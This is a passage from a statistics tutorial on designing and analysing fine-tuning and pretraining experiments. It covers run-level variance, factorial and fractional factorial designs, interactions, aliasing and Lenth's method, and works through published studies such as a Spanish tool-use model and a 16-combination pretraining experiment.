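Adding the run effect is not enough if the test still assumes a large sample. The chi-squared distribution for W is an approximation, and for a claim about recipes, the sample size that matters is the number of runs. If variation between runs dominates, one can calculate how often the likelihood-ratio test wrongly finds a difference at p < 0.05:

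| Runs per recipe | Degrees of freedom | False positives, likelihood-ratio test | Difference needed for p < 0.05 with a t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 21% | 4.3 SD |
| 3 | 4 | 13% | 2.3 SD |
| 5 | 8 | 9% | 1.5 SD |
| 10 | 18 | 7% | 0.9 SD |

The last column is in standard deviations between runs. Two runs per recipe are therefore enough to establish only a very large difference, no matter how many articles each run summarises.

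Two common corrections replace the chi-squared distribution with a t or F distribution that allows for the small sample. Satterthwaite's method estimates the degrees of freedom from the precision of the variance estimates. If the squared standard error is a sum of independent parts V₁, V₂ and so on, then

df = (V₁ + V₂ + …)² / (V₁²/df₁ + V₂²/df₂ + …)

In the fourth analysis of R3F, strength contributes 8.5 with two degrees of freedom, noise type 0.24 with one, and seed 0.24 with four. Satterthwaite's method combines these into 2.2 degrees of freedom, close to the two for strength because its contribution is by far the largest. The Kenward–Roger method also widens the standard error to allow for uncertainty in the estimated variances. R's lmerTest package offers both methods, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) includes code for a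 model with the same structure, with independent chat sessions in place of runs.

When every run answers the same items, the mixed model and a t-test on the run averages normally both have 2n − 2 degrees of freedom for n runs per recipe. They then give the same p-value, so a small study can use the simpler t-test, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends as the safe default. The mixed model is more useful when some runs or items are missing, or when the difference between recipes depends on the item. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that models without item-specific differences could lead to overly optimistic conclusions about automatic grading.

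With few runs, the software may also estimate the run variance as exactly zero. The fit then reduces to the article-only model and gives that model's tiny p-values. In a simulation with weakly related questions, Mandujano Reyes found that the software set both variance components to zero. Checking the estimated run variance before reading the p-value would reveal this problem.

Even thousands of runs can leave few degrees of freedom. Boquet, Delisle and colleagues (2019), in *DECoVaC*, compared three image classifiers that learn new categories from a few examples, each trained with two optimisers. They report 9,000 runs, but the test for differences had only 57 degrees of freedom. Hyperparameter settings had a standard deviation of 4.2 points, compared with 0.6 for seeds and 2.1 for the remainder. Repeating a setting many times therefore added little information about the average over settings.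 (The published likelihoods suggest that the analysis used nearer 1,000 runs, which is still far more than 57.)

### Tuned R3F and the average over a grid

A defender of R3F can fairly object that nobody would keep λ = 0.1 after seeing its results. The average over the grid estimates the result of picking one of the six settings at random, but most users would try a few on validation data and keep the best. Evaluating R3F as they would use it requires comparing tuned recipes, as with the LoRA variants.

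The published figures allow only a rough estimate of how well R3F would score when tuned. If the two weaker strengths scored about the same, the variance component for strength implies that λ = 0.1 scored 9 to 11 points lower and that the other two averaged between 44.0 and 44.6, depending on whether the software used REML or ordinary maximum likelihood. Plain BART's 44.15 lies within that range, so tuned R3F might be half a point better than plain BART or no better.

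The grid average also depends on which regularisation strengths (λ) are in the grid. As λ approaches zero, R3F becomes ordinary fine-tuning. Adding two even weaker strengths that scored like the current weak ones would cut the deficit from 3.1 points to about 1.9 without any change to the method. The baseline had no similar disadvantage, because only its seed varied. Its average would also have fallen if the grid had included a learning rate far too high for BART.

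But the grid is relevant to the claim that R3F makes fine-tuning more stable. Aghajanyan and colleagues developed R3F because existing methods were unstable across hyperparameter settings, so it is a fair criticism that Hagmann and colleagues found R3F had a setting of its own that could ruin the result. Comparing the stability of the two recipes would require varying the settings they share, such as the learning rate, by the same amounts in both.

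The value of λ made almost no difference on the second dataset, Reddit TIFU, which consists of informal online posts. The original paper had reported a ROUGE-1 gain from 24.19 to 30.31 on this dataset but did not specify its split into training and test sets. Using another split, Hagmann and colleagues found a significant advantage for the best R3F run only on ROUGE-2. The different split, or differences in how the two groups trained the baseline, may explain why they did not reproduce the ROUGE-1 gain.

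Hagmann and colleagues present their method as a way to understand experiments rather than a decisive way to rank models, and note that the field has no standard for choosing the range of a hyperparameter search. To find out whether tuned R3F is better, one could tune and retrain both recipes as suggested for the LoRA variants, then test the difference with a model that includes a run effect. The number of runs needed depends on how much R3F varies between seeds at its chosen setting. If R3F's standard deviation is 0.2 points, as for plain BART, four runs per recipe would give 90% power to detect a difference of 0.57. If it is 1.1 points, as the seed component suggests, each recipe would need about 41 runs to detect the same difference with the same power.

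## Two factors at once: training corpus and learning rate

A factorial design varies two or more training variables, called factors, in one experiment. Each factor takes a few values, called levels, and a full factorial trains the model at every combination of levels. The R3F grid was a full factorial that crossed three regularisation strengths with two noise types. The smallest full factorial has two factors with two levels each, which makes four combinations, or cells.

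In *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, Santillana (2026) used this smallest version to find out which part of a repair had worked. VectraYX-1B, a Spanish-language security model with 1.1 billion weights, was supposed to request tools by writing a short structured command, for example to look something up in a database of software vulnerabilities. It almost never wrote one. An automatic benchmark had missed the fault because it gave credit for mentioning a tool's name in ordinary prose. A new fine-tuning recipe fixed the fault but changed four things at once. Santillana ruled out two of them, which left a more diverse corpus and a learning rate five times higher.

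### Five runs with the same number of steps

The narrow corpus had 12,801 examples of tool use and security reasoning. The diverse corpus added general conversations, for a total of 23,502 examples. The learning rate was either 2 × 10⁻⁶ or 1 × 10⁻⁵. Two earlier recipes roughly matched two of the four cells, but they had started from different checkpoints and trained for different numbers of steps, so Santillana trained new models for all four cells. Santillana ran the cell with the diverse corpus and the high rate twice, with different seeds, and the other three once each.

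Every run took 2,202 steps of 32 examples, which is three passes through the diverse corpus. Three passes through the narrow corpus would take only 1,200 steps, so if the runs had been matched on passes, a better result from the diverse corpus might have come from longer training. Corpus and training length would then be confounded, meaning that they change together and their effects cannot be separated. Matching on steps removes this problem but leaves a smaller one, because each narrow example comes up about 5.5 times instead of three. No design can equalise both steps and passes while the corpora differ in size.

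The test had 166 prompts that called for a tool and 72 that needed only an ordinary answer. These are the results in per cent:

| Corpus and learning rate | Right tool chosen | Tool prompts passed | No call when none was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, low | 68.5 | 54.2 | 37.5 |
| Narrow, high | 78.3 | 60.8 | 45.8 |
| Diverse, low | 75.9 | 58.4 | 58.3 |
| Diverse, high (seed 42) | 79.5 | 60.2 | 51.4 |
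| Diverse, high (seed 43) | 77.1 | 60.2 | 50.0 |

The runs with the two seeds passed the same share of tool prompts, though their results differed on six prompts. Their scores for choosing the right tool differed by 2.4 points. With the diverse corpus, raising the learning rate also improved this score by 2.4 points, from 75.9 to an average of 78.3. Changing the seed moved the score as much as the effect the experiment was meant to detect, and Santillana does not claim that the learning rate had an effect with the diverse corpus.

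### Main effects and the interaction

Averaging the two seeds gives a two-by-two table for the choice of tool:

| | Low rate | High rate | Effect of rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow corpus | 68.5 | 78.3 | +9.8 |
| Diverse corpus | 75.9 | 78.3 | +2.4 |
| Effect of corpus | +7.4 | 0.0 | |

The main effect of a factor is its average effect over the levels of the other factor, which is (9.8 + 2.4)/2 = 6.1 points for the learning rate and (7.4 + 0.0)/2 = 3.7 points for the corpus. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of one factor. It is −7.4 points whether calculated from the learning rate (2.4 − 9.8) or the corpus (0.0 − 7.4). If the effects added up, making both changes would have raised the score from 68.5 to 85.7, but the score reached only 78.3. Santillana describes the two changes as substitutable, since either one alone brings most of the gain.

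A main effect can be small because it averages two opposite effects. On the prompts that needed no tool, the higher learning rate improved the score by 8.3 points with the narrow corpus and lowered it by 7.6 points with the diverse one. The main effect of the learning rate is therefore less than half a point, but that is not a good reason to ignore the learning rate.

All these numbers describe five trained models. A claim about the recipes must also account for run-to-run variation, which can be estimated only from the one cell trained with two seeds. Those seeds differ by 2.4 points on choice of tool, which gives a standard deviation of 2.4/√2 = 1.7 points and a standard error of about 3.2 points for the interaction. Because two runs leave only one degree of freedom, a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors each way, making the interaction −7.4 ± 40 points. Santillana reports no interval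 for it and says the data could not support one.

The paper reports very small p-values from tests that compare two trained models prompt by prompt. At the low learning rate, the diverse model correctly avoided a tool call on 15 prompts where the narrow model failed, and the reverse never happened (p = 0.00006). Santillana then began a second run of the narrow, low-rate cell, which stopped early, at step 880. At that step, the first seed avoided needless calls on 38.9% of the prompts and the second on 56.9%. The second seed succeeded on 13 prompts where the first failed, and the reverse never happened (p = 0.0002), so two runs of the same recipe differed highly significantly on the same test. The diverse model scored 55.6% at that step, no better than the second narrow seed, and Santillana now treats the benefit of diversity on this measure as a hypothesis.

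In this check, the diverse model was still better at choosing the right tool. At step 880 it scored 75.9%, compared with 69.1% and 68.5% for the two narrow seeds, although the diverse cell still has only one run.

Santillana also concludes that some cells vary more between seeds than others, because the two narrow seeds differed by 13 prompts and the two diverse seeds by a net one. That may be true, but two pairs of runs are weak evidence. Even if both cells had the same variance, one gap would be at least 13 times the other about one time in ten.

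### Why interactions need more runs

Suppose N runs are split equally between four cells, and scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ. A main effect compares the mean of N/2 runs with the mean of the other N/2:

standard error of a main effect = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction combines four means of N/4 runs each:

standard error of the interaction = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

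An interaction's standard error is twice that of a main effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many runs, and detecting one half the size takes 16 times as many. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, gives the example of a study with 80% power for its main effect and an interaction half that size. The main effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero and the interaction only 0.7, so the study would detect the interaction about one time in ten. Because an estimate must lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least 2.8 times the true size. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows the same fourfold increase in medical trials each time the interaction halves, with the required sample rising from 664 people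 to 2,656 and then 10,624.

The factor of 16 isn't universal. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* points out that the likely size of an interaction depends on its shape. For an effect of 10 points at one level of the other factor, the formulas above give:

| Effect at the other level | Main effect | Interaction (absolute size) | Runs for the interaction, relative to the main effect |
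|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (shrinks) | 8 | 4 | 16 times |
| 5 (halves) | 7.5 | 5 | 9 times |
| 0 (disappears) | 5 | 10 | the same |
| −10 (reverses) | 0 | 20 | no number of runs would show a main effect |

In the tool-use study, the corpus's effect on tool choice disappeared at the high learning rate. If that pattern is real, the interaction is as easy to detect as the main effect of the corpus. Many fine-tuning questions are about cases like those in the first two rows, where a method helps in every setting but somewhat less in one, and those interactions take many runs to establish.

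### Different scales for the same interaction

Many textbooks define the interaction as half the difference of differences, which for the choice of tool would be −3.7 instead of −7.4. The standard error is also halved, to 2σ/√N, the same as for a main effect. The test doesn't change, because the ratio of the estimate to its standard error stays the same. The fourfold penalty seems to disappear only because "an interaction as large as the main effect" now means a difference of differences twice as large. A statistics blog post, *is the power to test an interaction effect less than that for a main effect* (2019), shows that the answer to its title depends on which definition is used.

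The coefficients in a regression depend on how the software codes the factor levels. If it codes the low level of each factor as −1 and the high level as +1, the coefficients are half the main effects and a quarter of the difference of differences, and all have the standard error σ/√N. If it codes the levels as 0 and 1 and the model includes the interaction, the learning-rate coefficient is 9.8, which is the effect in the narrow corpus only. A reader who mistakes it for the main effect of 6.1 will overstate the average benefit. Without an interaction in the model, the coding changes the scale of a factor's coefficient but not its t-value. *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, by Rocke, gives an example in which temperature raises a yield by 1.15 per degree, or 23 per 20 degrees, and the t-value is 4.54 in both cases.

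### Changing one factor at a time

Many people learn that a good experiment changes only one thing at a time. *Multi-Factor Experiments*, a set of lecture notes, argues that this wastes observations and misses interactions. In a two-level factorial, every run contributes to every main effect, because half the runs are at each level of each factor. To get the same precision by changing one factor at a time, an experimenter needs N/2 runs of the baseline and another N/2 for each of the k changes. That is (k + 1)N/2 runs, or (k + 1)/2 times as many:

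| Factors | Factorial | One at a time, same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 runs | 48 runs |
| 3 | 32 runs | 64 runs |
| 5 | 32 runs | 96 runs |

Stat-Ease, a company that sells software for designing experiments, gives the same ratio for three factors, with 8 runs against 16. (With five factors, 32 runs are one per cell. The next section covers designs that train only some of the cells.)

The order of the changes can also determine the conclusion. Starting from the narrow corpus and the low rate in Santillana's study, raising the rate first would have improved tool choice by 9.8 points. Adding the conversations would then have made no difference, so they would have looked useless. Adding the conversations first would have improved tool choice by 7.4 points, and raising the rate would then have added only 2.4. The blog post *interaction effects* (2022) notes that testing one factor at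 a time assumes interactions don't matter.

The bet can be reasonable for someone who will certainly keep the narrow corpus, because they need only the effect of the learning rate within that corpus. With 32 runs and σ = 4.4, three equal groups (a baseline and two single changes) estimate that effect with a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with 2.2 for the factorial. The factorial is better for estimating average effects and for showing whether an average is a fair summary.

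### A design with 32 runs

Take eight runs in each of four cells and a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the estimate from the three Greek runs. The last column allows for estimating σ from the data:

| Quantity | Standard error (points) | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect (16 runs against 16) | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Effect at one level of the other factor (8 against 8) | 2.2 | 6.4 |
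| Interaction | 3.1 | 9.0 |

The experiment can detect a moderate main effect but only a very large interaction. Detecting an interaction of 4.5 points would take about 120 runs.

Analysis of variance tests all three effects together. It splits the total squared variation of the 32 scores into one part for each effect and one for the differences between runs of the same cell, called error. The sum of squares is N × effect²/4 for a main effect and N × (difference of differences)²/16 for the interaction. Purdue University's formulas, which start from cell totals, give the same results. Each effect has one degree of freedom, and with n runs per cell, error has 4(n − 1), here 28. F is the effect's mean square (its sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom) divided by the mean square for error.

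Suppose that eight runs per cell had averaged exactly the four tool-choice scores above, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points within cells. The table would be:

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Sum of squares | Mean square | F | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1 | 297.7 | 297.7 | 15.4 | 0.0005 |
| Corpus | 1 | 109.5 | 109.5 | 5.7 | 0.02 |
| Interaction | 1 | 109.5 | 109.5 | 5.7 | 0.02 |
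| Error | 28 | 542.1 | 19.4 | | |
| Total | 31 | 1,058.8 | | | |

If an effect is zero, its mean square and the error mean square both estimate σ², so F should be near 1. With 1 and 28 degrees of freedom, F then exceeds 4.20 by chance 5% of the time. Each F here is the square of a t-value, which is the effect divided by its standard error. For the learning rate, (6.1/1.56)² is about 15.4. The corpus and the interaction have equal F-values because the corpus effect disappears at the high rate, as in the third row of the table of shapes.

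Researchers often test the interaction first and drop it from the model if it is not significant. *Multi-Factor Experiments* advises deciding beforehand whether to include it, because the later tests do not account for the model having been chosen using the same data. In a small study, a real interaction also has a good chance of not reaching significance in the first test. With eight runs per cell, keeping the interaction uses one of the 29 residual degrees of freedom.

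As with the misalignment datasets, a significant F-test for the corpus would support a claim about these two corpora, not about diversity in general.

### Method, size and architecture in one comparison

Arabov and Khaybullina (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, compared ways to adapt models to Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. One method was full fine-tuning and another was QLoRA, which trains LoRA matrices on a base model compressed to 4 bits per weight. On a two-class text task, QLoRA on an 8-billion-weight model beat full fine-tuning of much smaller ones (p < 0.001). These are the accuracies for the large model and the better of two small ones:

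| | XLM-R (278 million weights) | YandexGPT-5-Lite (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 65.9 | – |
| QLoRA | – | 73.7 |

The method, the size and the architecture all change between the two filled cells, so the 7.8-point gap could come from any of them. More seeds or more test documents would make the estimate of the gap more precise but wouldn't explain it. Arabov and Khaybullina say this, and add that separating the effects would take a crossed design with both methods on the same architectures. Full fine-tuning of the large model did not fit on their 24 GB graphics card, but low-rank training of XLM-R should have fit. That run would have measured the effect of the method on a small model, though not on a large one.

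In another crossed part of the study, the researchers trained three base models with QLoRA, both with and without extra pretraining on Bashkir text beforehand. The extra pretraining improved perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by 0.58 for Phi-3-mini and 0.33 for YandexGPT-5-Lite, but worsened it by 1.15 for Mistral-7B. The average effect is close to zero, even though each model's perplexity changed by at least 0.33. All the QLoRA runs used one seed, and the published intervals cover only the choice of test documents, so the variation in these effects between runs is unknown.

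### Grids with one run per cell

A full factorial with one run per cell provides no estimate of error. With four cells, the mean, two main effects and the interaction fit the four scores exactly. The usual solution is to assume that some interactions are zero and use them to estimate error. The *full factorial example* in the documentation for the software package pyDOE does this with interactions of four or five factors, which are rarely large. A two-by-two grid has only the interaction between its two factors. For the four tool-choice averages, this method gives p = 0.35 for the learning rate, because it treats the 7.4-point interaction as noise and leaves one degree of freedom for estimating error.

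Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, had far more cells. Theirs is a pretraining study, with about 1,000 runs, on whether a small Arabic corpus goes further if one mixes in English text or tunes the hyperparameters. At each of three model sizes, they crossed seven mixing levels with five learning rates and five values of weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Each cell had one run. The variation in the loss on Arabic text divided as follows:

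| Model size (weights) | Three main effects | Interactions of two factors | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 million | 84% | 15% | 1% |
| 600 million | 69% | 29% | 2% |
| 1.43 billion | 12% | 50% | 39% |

As in the earlier grids, the remainder mixes interaction (here of all three factors) with noise. When it is small, both must be small, so single runs were good enough for the two smaller models. A large remainder could come from either. Jeha and colleagues attribute the 39% to real interactions, because it falls to about 4% without the five worst of the 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. That shows where the variation is, but not whether it would recur. Unlucky seeds, like those that failed in the BERT experiments, could produce the same pattern. Repeating a few of the runs at those five settings with new seeds would show whether the cause is interaction or noise.

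Terms with many degrees of freedom also tend to have larger percentages, since each degree of freedom picks up some noise. If no cells are missing, the remainder for the largest model has 96 degrees of freedom and accounts for 0.40% of the variation per degree of freedom. The interaction between mixing and weight decay accounts for 9.4% over 24 degrees of freedom, or 0.39% each, which is no more than the remainder. The interaction between learning rate and weight decay stands out much more clearly, at 1.5% per degree of freedom.

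These shares also depend on which levels of each factor are tested. In a separate grid of 175 runs with a model of 150 million weights, the size of the Arabic corpus accounted for 58% of the variation and its interaction with the learning rate for 37%. Much of that interaction came from the lowest learning rate, which left the model badly undertrained on large corpora. When Jeha and colleagues kept only the settings within 9% of the best, corpus size's share rose to at least 94%.

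In federated fine-tuning with LoRA, many clients train on their own data and a server averages their LoRA matrices. In *Sustainable Federated Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, Ribeiro, Moreira and colleagues (2026) ran a two-by-two grid of model size (135 or 360 million weights) and training steps per client in each round (10 or 100), with one run per cell on each of three types of GPU. The number of steps accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation in energy use. Ribeiro and colleagues call these shares descriptive because the design leaves no degrees of freedom for a test. They also note that the result depends on the chosen ranges, which spanned a tenfold increase in steps but less than a threefold increase in model size.

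If neither factor had any effect, one of the three terms would still account for at least 85% of the variation about one time in four. The effect of steps on energy use is believable without a test, though, because ten times as many steps should use more energy, and the increase was six- to eightfold. The results for average GPU power are more doubtful. On one GPU type, steps explained 99.8% of the variation, but on another the two factors explained 35% and 40% and their interaction explained 25%, which the researchers say may reflect variation between runs.

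In the energy figures, too, the interaction depends on the scale used. On one GPU type, the gap between the two models grew from 0.24 to 2.22 kilowatt-hours as the number of steps increased. Total consumption also rose several times, so the gap changed much less in percentage terms. Most of the interaction would probably disappear on a logarithmic scale.

An experimenter who can't repeat every cell can still estimate σ by repeating some of them. *Inference for Full and Fractional Factorial Studies*, a textbook chapter, describes a materials experiment in which seven cells had two measurements and the rest had one. Pooling the seven within-cell variances, as with the pairs of misalignment runs, gives an estimate of σ with seven degrees of freedom that also applies to the cells measured once. In Santillana's study, three more completed runs, one for each unrepeated cell, would have raised the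 degrees of freedom from one to four and cut the multiplier for a 95% interval from 12.7 to 2.8. If σ had stayed at 1.7 points, the uncertainty in the interaction would have fallen from 40 points to about 7.

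## Five factors in 32 runs: a fractional factorial experiment

Each extra two-level factor doubles the number of runs in a full factorial, so five factors need 32 runs before any are repeated. A fractional factorial design, which the statistician David Finney introduced in 1945, uses only a balanced selection of the combinations. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used one to test five published improvements to language models, training 16 of the 32 combinations with two seeds each. The experiment was on pretraining, but the same design would work for fine-tuning.

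### Choosing 16 combinations

The baseline was a language model with 51 million weights, trained on about 300 million tokens of web text. Each of the five changes was either on or off:

- G adds a gate that scales the output of each attention layer, and narrows other layers to keep the model's size about the same.
- M trains the main weight matrices with Muon, a newer optimiser, instead of AdamW.
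- S adds extra normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values.
- E replaces most of the feed-forward layers with a mixture of small experts.
- H replaces six of the eight attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, which summarises earlier text in a memory of fixed size.

To choose the combinations, code each change as +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off, and keep those where

G × M × S × E × H = +1

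The product is positive when an even number of changes are off, so one, three or all five are on. That gives 5 + 10 + 1 = 16 combinations, which do not include the baseline, where every change is off.

The result of each run is its loss on held-out text, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), and lower is better. A drop of 0.1 nats means that the model gives the correct next token a probability about 10% higher on average. Sengupta prints the individual losses only for the model with all five changes, but its loss and the 15 published contrasts are enough to reconstruct the rest. For the first seed they are, to within about 0.0002:

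| Gate on | Loss | Gate off | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 3.8787 | M | 3.8160 |
| GMS | 3.8241 | S | 3.8736 |
| GME | 3.7364 | E | 3.8095 |
| GMH | 3.8123 | H | 3.8224 |
| GSE | 3.7538 | MSE | 3.7023 |
| GSH | 3.8199 | MSH | 3.7854 |
| GEH | 3.7508 | MEH | 3.6967 |
| GMSEH | 3.6792 | SEH | 3.7325 |
| Mean | 3.7819 | Mean | 3.7798 |

A contrast is the difference between two such means. For the gate it is 3.7819 − 3.7798 = +0.0021, so the models with a gate did slightly worse. Each of the other changes is on in four of the eight models in each group, so their average effects cancel. For the interaction between G and M, the two groups are the eight models where the codes of G and M multiply to +1 (both on or both off) and the eight where they multiply to −1 (only one on). Their means are 3.7863 and 3.7755, so the contrast is +0.0108.

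### Effects that share a contrast

An even number of the other four changes are on in the left half of the table, and an odd number in the right half. The product of their four codes is therefore +1 throughout the left half and −1 throughout the right, so the gate's contrast is also the contrast for the four-way interaction MSEH. Two effects that share a contrast are called aliases, and the experiment measures only their sum.

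The selection rule, GMSEH = 1, determines every pair of aliases. Each code multiplied by itself is 1, so multiplying both sides of the rule by G gives MSEH = G, and multiplying both sides by GM gives SEH = GM. *Fractional factorial designs*, a chapter of lecture notes, lists the full scheme for five factors, in which every main effect is aliased with a four-way interaction and every two-way interaction with a three-way one. Reading a contrast as the simpler effect assumes that the more complex one is close to zero.

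The resolution of a design is the number of factors in the shortest product that its selection rule holds constant, written in Roman numerals. Sengupta's design has resolution V. At resolution IV, main effects are still separate from two-way interactions, but some two-way interactions are aliases of each other. At resolution III, some main effects are aliases of two-way interactions. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) notes that a resolution V design usually takes too many runs when the aim is only to find the few important factors among many.

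A lower resolution can defeat the purpose of an experiment. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of a coding agent, called R, S, X and M, in eight of the 16 combinations. The paper rejects testing one component at a time because that could miss a case where R and S help only together. But its design has resolution IV, so the interaction of R and S is aliased with the interaction of X and M. The eight combinations could show that one of these pairs interacts, but not which one.

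A lower resolution is sometimes sensible. The lecture notes describe an experiment on steel springs with five factors, A to E, whose 16 runs held BCDE constant instead of ABCDE. Some pairs of two-way interactions, such as BC and DE, share a contrast, but each two-way interaction involving A is aliased only with a four-way interaction. This design would suit an experimenter who expects one factor, such as the learning rate, to interact with the others.

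Repeating the runs doesn't separate aliases. Suppose the gate lowered the loss by 0.010 and the MSEH interaction raised it by 0.012. Every repeat would estimate their sum, +0.002, and a hundred seeds would only make that estimate more precise. *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024) remarks that it would be extremely uncommon to replicate a half fraction when one could run the full design instead. Sengupta's 32 runs could have covered all 32 combinations once, with the same standard errors and no aliases. The repeats did measure the noise directly, though.

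### Two estimates of the noise

These are the contrasts for both seeds, in nats, sorted by their size with seed 0. A negative value for a single change means that it helped:

| Contrast / alias | Mean of both seeds | Seed 0 | Seed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E / GMSH | −0.0983 | −0.0964 | −0.1001 |
| M / GSEH | −0.0506 | −0.0486 | −0.0526 |
| H / GMSE | −0.0365 | −0.0369 | −0.0361 |
| S / GMEH | −0.0194 | −0.0190 | −0.0198 |
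| SE / GMH | −0.0111 | −0.0124 | −0.0099 |
| GM / SEH | +0.0116 | +0.0108 | +0.0124 |
| MH / GSE | +0.0122 | +0.0106 | +0.0139 |
| ME / GSH | −0.0092 | −0.0094 | −0.0090 |
| GE / MSH | −0.0068 | −0.0073 | −0.0063 |
| GS / MEH | −0.0052 | −0.0063 | −0.0041 |
| GH / MSE | +0.0012 | +0.0042 | −0.0018 |
| SH / GME | +0.0030 | +0.0027 | +0.0033 |
| G / MSEH | +0.0018 | +0.0021 | +0.0015 |
| MS / GEH | −0.0004 | +0.0014 | −0.0021 |
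| EH / GMS | +0.0003 | +0.0012 | −0.0005 |

With only the first seed, each combination has one run and nothing is left over to estimate the noise. Sengupta therefore began with a method that Russell Lenth published in 1989. It assumes that most of the effects are really zero, so that most of the contrasts are pure noise and their typical size shows how large the noise is. Grömping (2015), in *Augmented Half Normal Effects Plots*, gives the steps, which are easy to follow with the seed 0 column:

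1. Take the median size of the 15 contrasts, ignoring signs (0.0094), and multiply it by 1.5 to get 0.0141. The factor is there because the median size of normally distributed noise is about two thirds of its standard deviation.
2. Set aside every contrast larger than 2.5 times that figure, or 0.035. This removes E, M and H.
3. Take the median of the remaining 12 (0.0068) and multiply it by 1.5 again. The result, 0.0102, is the pseudo-standard error of a contrast.

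A contrast of 16 runs has a standard error of 2σ/√16 = σ/2, so Lenth's pseudo-standard error of 0.0102 implies a standard deviation between runs of about 0.020 nats. The usual margin of error is the pseudo-standard error times a t-value with 15/3 = 5 degrees of freedom, or 0.0102 × 2.57 = 0.026 nats. Only the effects of E, M and H exceed this margin.

The repeated runs gave a much smaller figure. When two runs of one combination differ by δ, they estimate the variance as δ²/2 with one degree of freedom. Fifteen combinations had two runs each, and Sengupta ran the H-only combination five times, which adds four degrees of freedom. The weighted average is

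σ² = (4 × s²_H + sum of the 15 values of δ²/2) / 19

where s²_H is the variance of the five H-only runs. This gives σ = 0.0036, less than a fifth of the figure from Lenth's method.

Averaging two seeds divides each contrast's standard error by √2, to σ/(2√2) = 0.0036/2.83 = 0.0013. Keeping the chance of any false alarm among the 15 contrasts at 5% requires a stricter test for each one (the next section covers such corrections). With 19 degrees of freedom, the t-value is about 3.35, so the margin is 0.0043 nats.

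Ten of the 15 mean contrasts exceed this margin: E, M, H, S and six interactions. The same ten exceed the one-seed margin of 0.0060 (from σ = 0.0036) in the seed 0 column alone, so the extra data from the second seed does not explain why so many do. Lenth's margin did not include a correction for 15 comparisons. With that correction, it would have been 0.053, and only E would have exceeded it.

Lenth's method went wrong here because most of the effects were real, so the typical contrast measured signal as well as noise. Grömping describes the same pattern in an experiment that tested five drugs against the herpes simplex virus, using a similar 16-run design with each combination run twice. Six effects were significant at the 5% level when judged by the repeats, but only three by Lenth's method. Grömping thinks many small effects are the most likely explanation, since all five drugs were known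 to work.

Repeats can also understate the variation between runs. Grömping recalls an industrial experiment in which engineers repeated every run but did not reset one source of variation that they considered negligible. It turned out to be large, so the repeats agreed far too well, and the experiment produced nothing useful. Repeated runs measure only the variation from sources that the experimenter lets change between them. In Sengupta's study, the seed changed both the initial weights and the stretch of training text, so the estimate covers both.

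### The gate and the interactions

Adding the gate to the baseline lowered the loss by 0.019 nats with the first seed, but its average effect over the 16 combinations was +0.0018, well within the margin. If the three-way effects are negligible, part of this difference comes from the optimiser, since on average the gate lowered the loss by 0.010 without Muon and raised it by 0.013 with Muon.

Those figures are the gate's contrast minus and plus the GM contrast. An interaction contrast here is half the difference of differences used in the previous section, so a contrast of 0.012 means one change alters the other's benefit by 0.024. In the largest interaction, MH, Gated DeltaNet lowered the loss by 0.049 without Muon but only 0.024 with it. Extra normalisation and experts reinforced each other, since normalisation lowered the loss by 0.008 without experts and 0.031 with them.

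The three largest interactions with the first seed (SE, GM and MH) kept their signs with the second seed and again exceeded the single-seed margin. Across all ten interaction contrasts, the estimates from the two seeds had a correlation of 0.94. This is good evidence that the contrasts are not noise, but it does not show whether GM or its alias SEH is responsible for the GM contrast.

Sengupta concludes that the gains mostly combine. The averages support this, but the baseline run is a reason for some caution. The G-only model had a loss of 3.879, so the baseline's must have been about 3.898. The main effects and two-way interactions from the same seed predict a baseline loss of 3.878, which would mean the gate alone gave almost no benefit. The gap of 0.020 is about four times its standard error of 0.005 (√2 × 0.0036). Unless that baseline run was unusual, the higher-order effects that the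 design treats as negligible add up to about 0.02 nats for this combination, more than any of the interaction contrasts.

Someone choosing improvements could overestimate their combined benefit by testing each one separately and adding up the gains. Measured one at a time against the baseline, the five changes lower the loss by a total of about 0.29 nats, but together they lower it by 0.22. This comparison depends heavily on a single baseline run, so a few more baseline runs would be the easiest way to check it.

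With each seed, the model with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16. Sengupta did not train a model with the other four changes but without the gate, so neither this result nor the gate's near-zero average effect shows whether the gate should be kept.

### What the margin assumes

The pooled estimate assumes that every combination is equally noisy, and two runs per combination are too few to check this. Loughin and Zhang (2019), in *A Comparison of Location-Effect Identification Methods for Unreplicated Fractional Factorials*, explain that when the noise is unequal, all contrasts still have the same variance because each one uses every run, but their errors become correlated. If one factor triples the standard deviation, the errors of some pairs of contrasts have a correlation of 0.8. In their simulations, Lenth's method and two others still performed well, but a permutation-based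 method produced too many false positives.

Runs with the same seed also saw identical batches of text. If one seed's text is harder to learn from, all 16 of its losses rise together and the contrasts don't change. The average loss was 3.781 with both seeds, so there is no sign of such a shift. But if some text particularly suited, say, the models with experts, it would move the E contrast without moving the average. Two seeds per contrast are too few to tell whether this makes some contrasts noisier than others.

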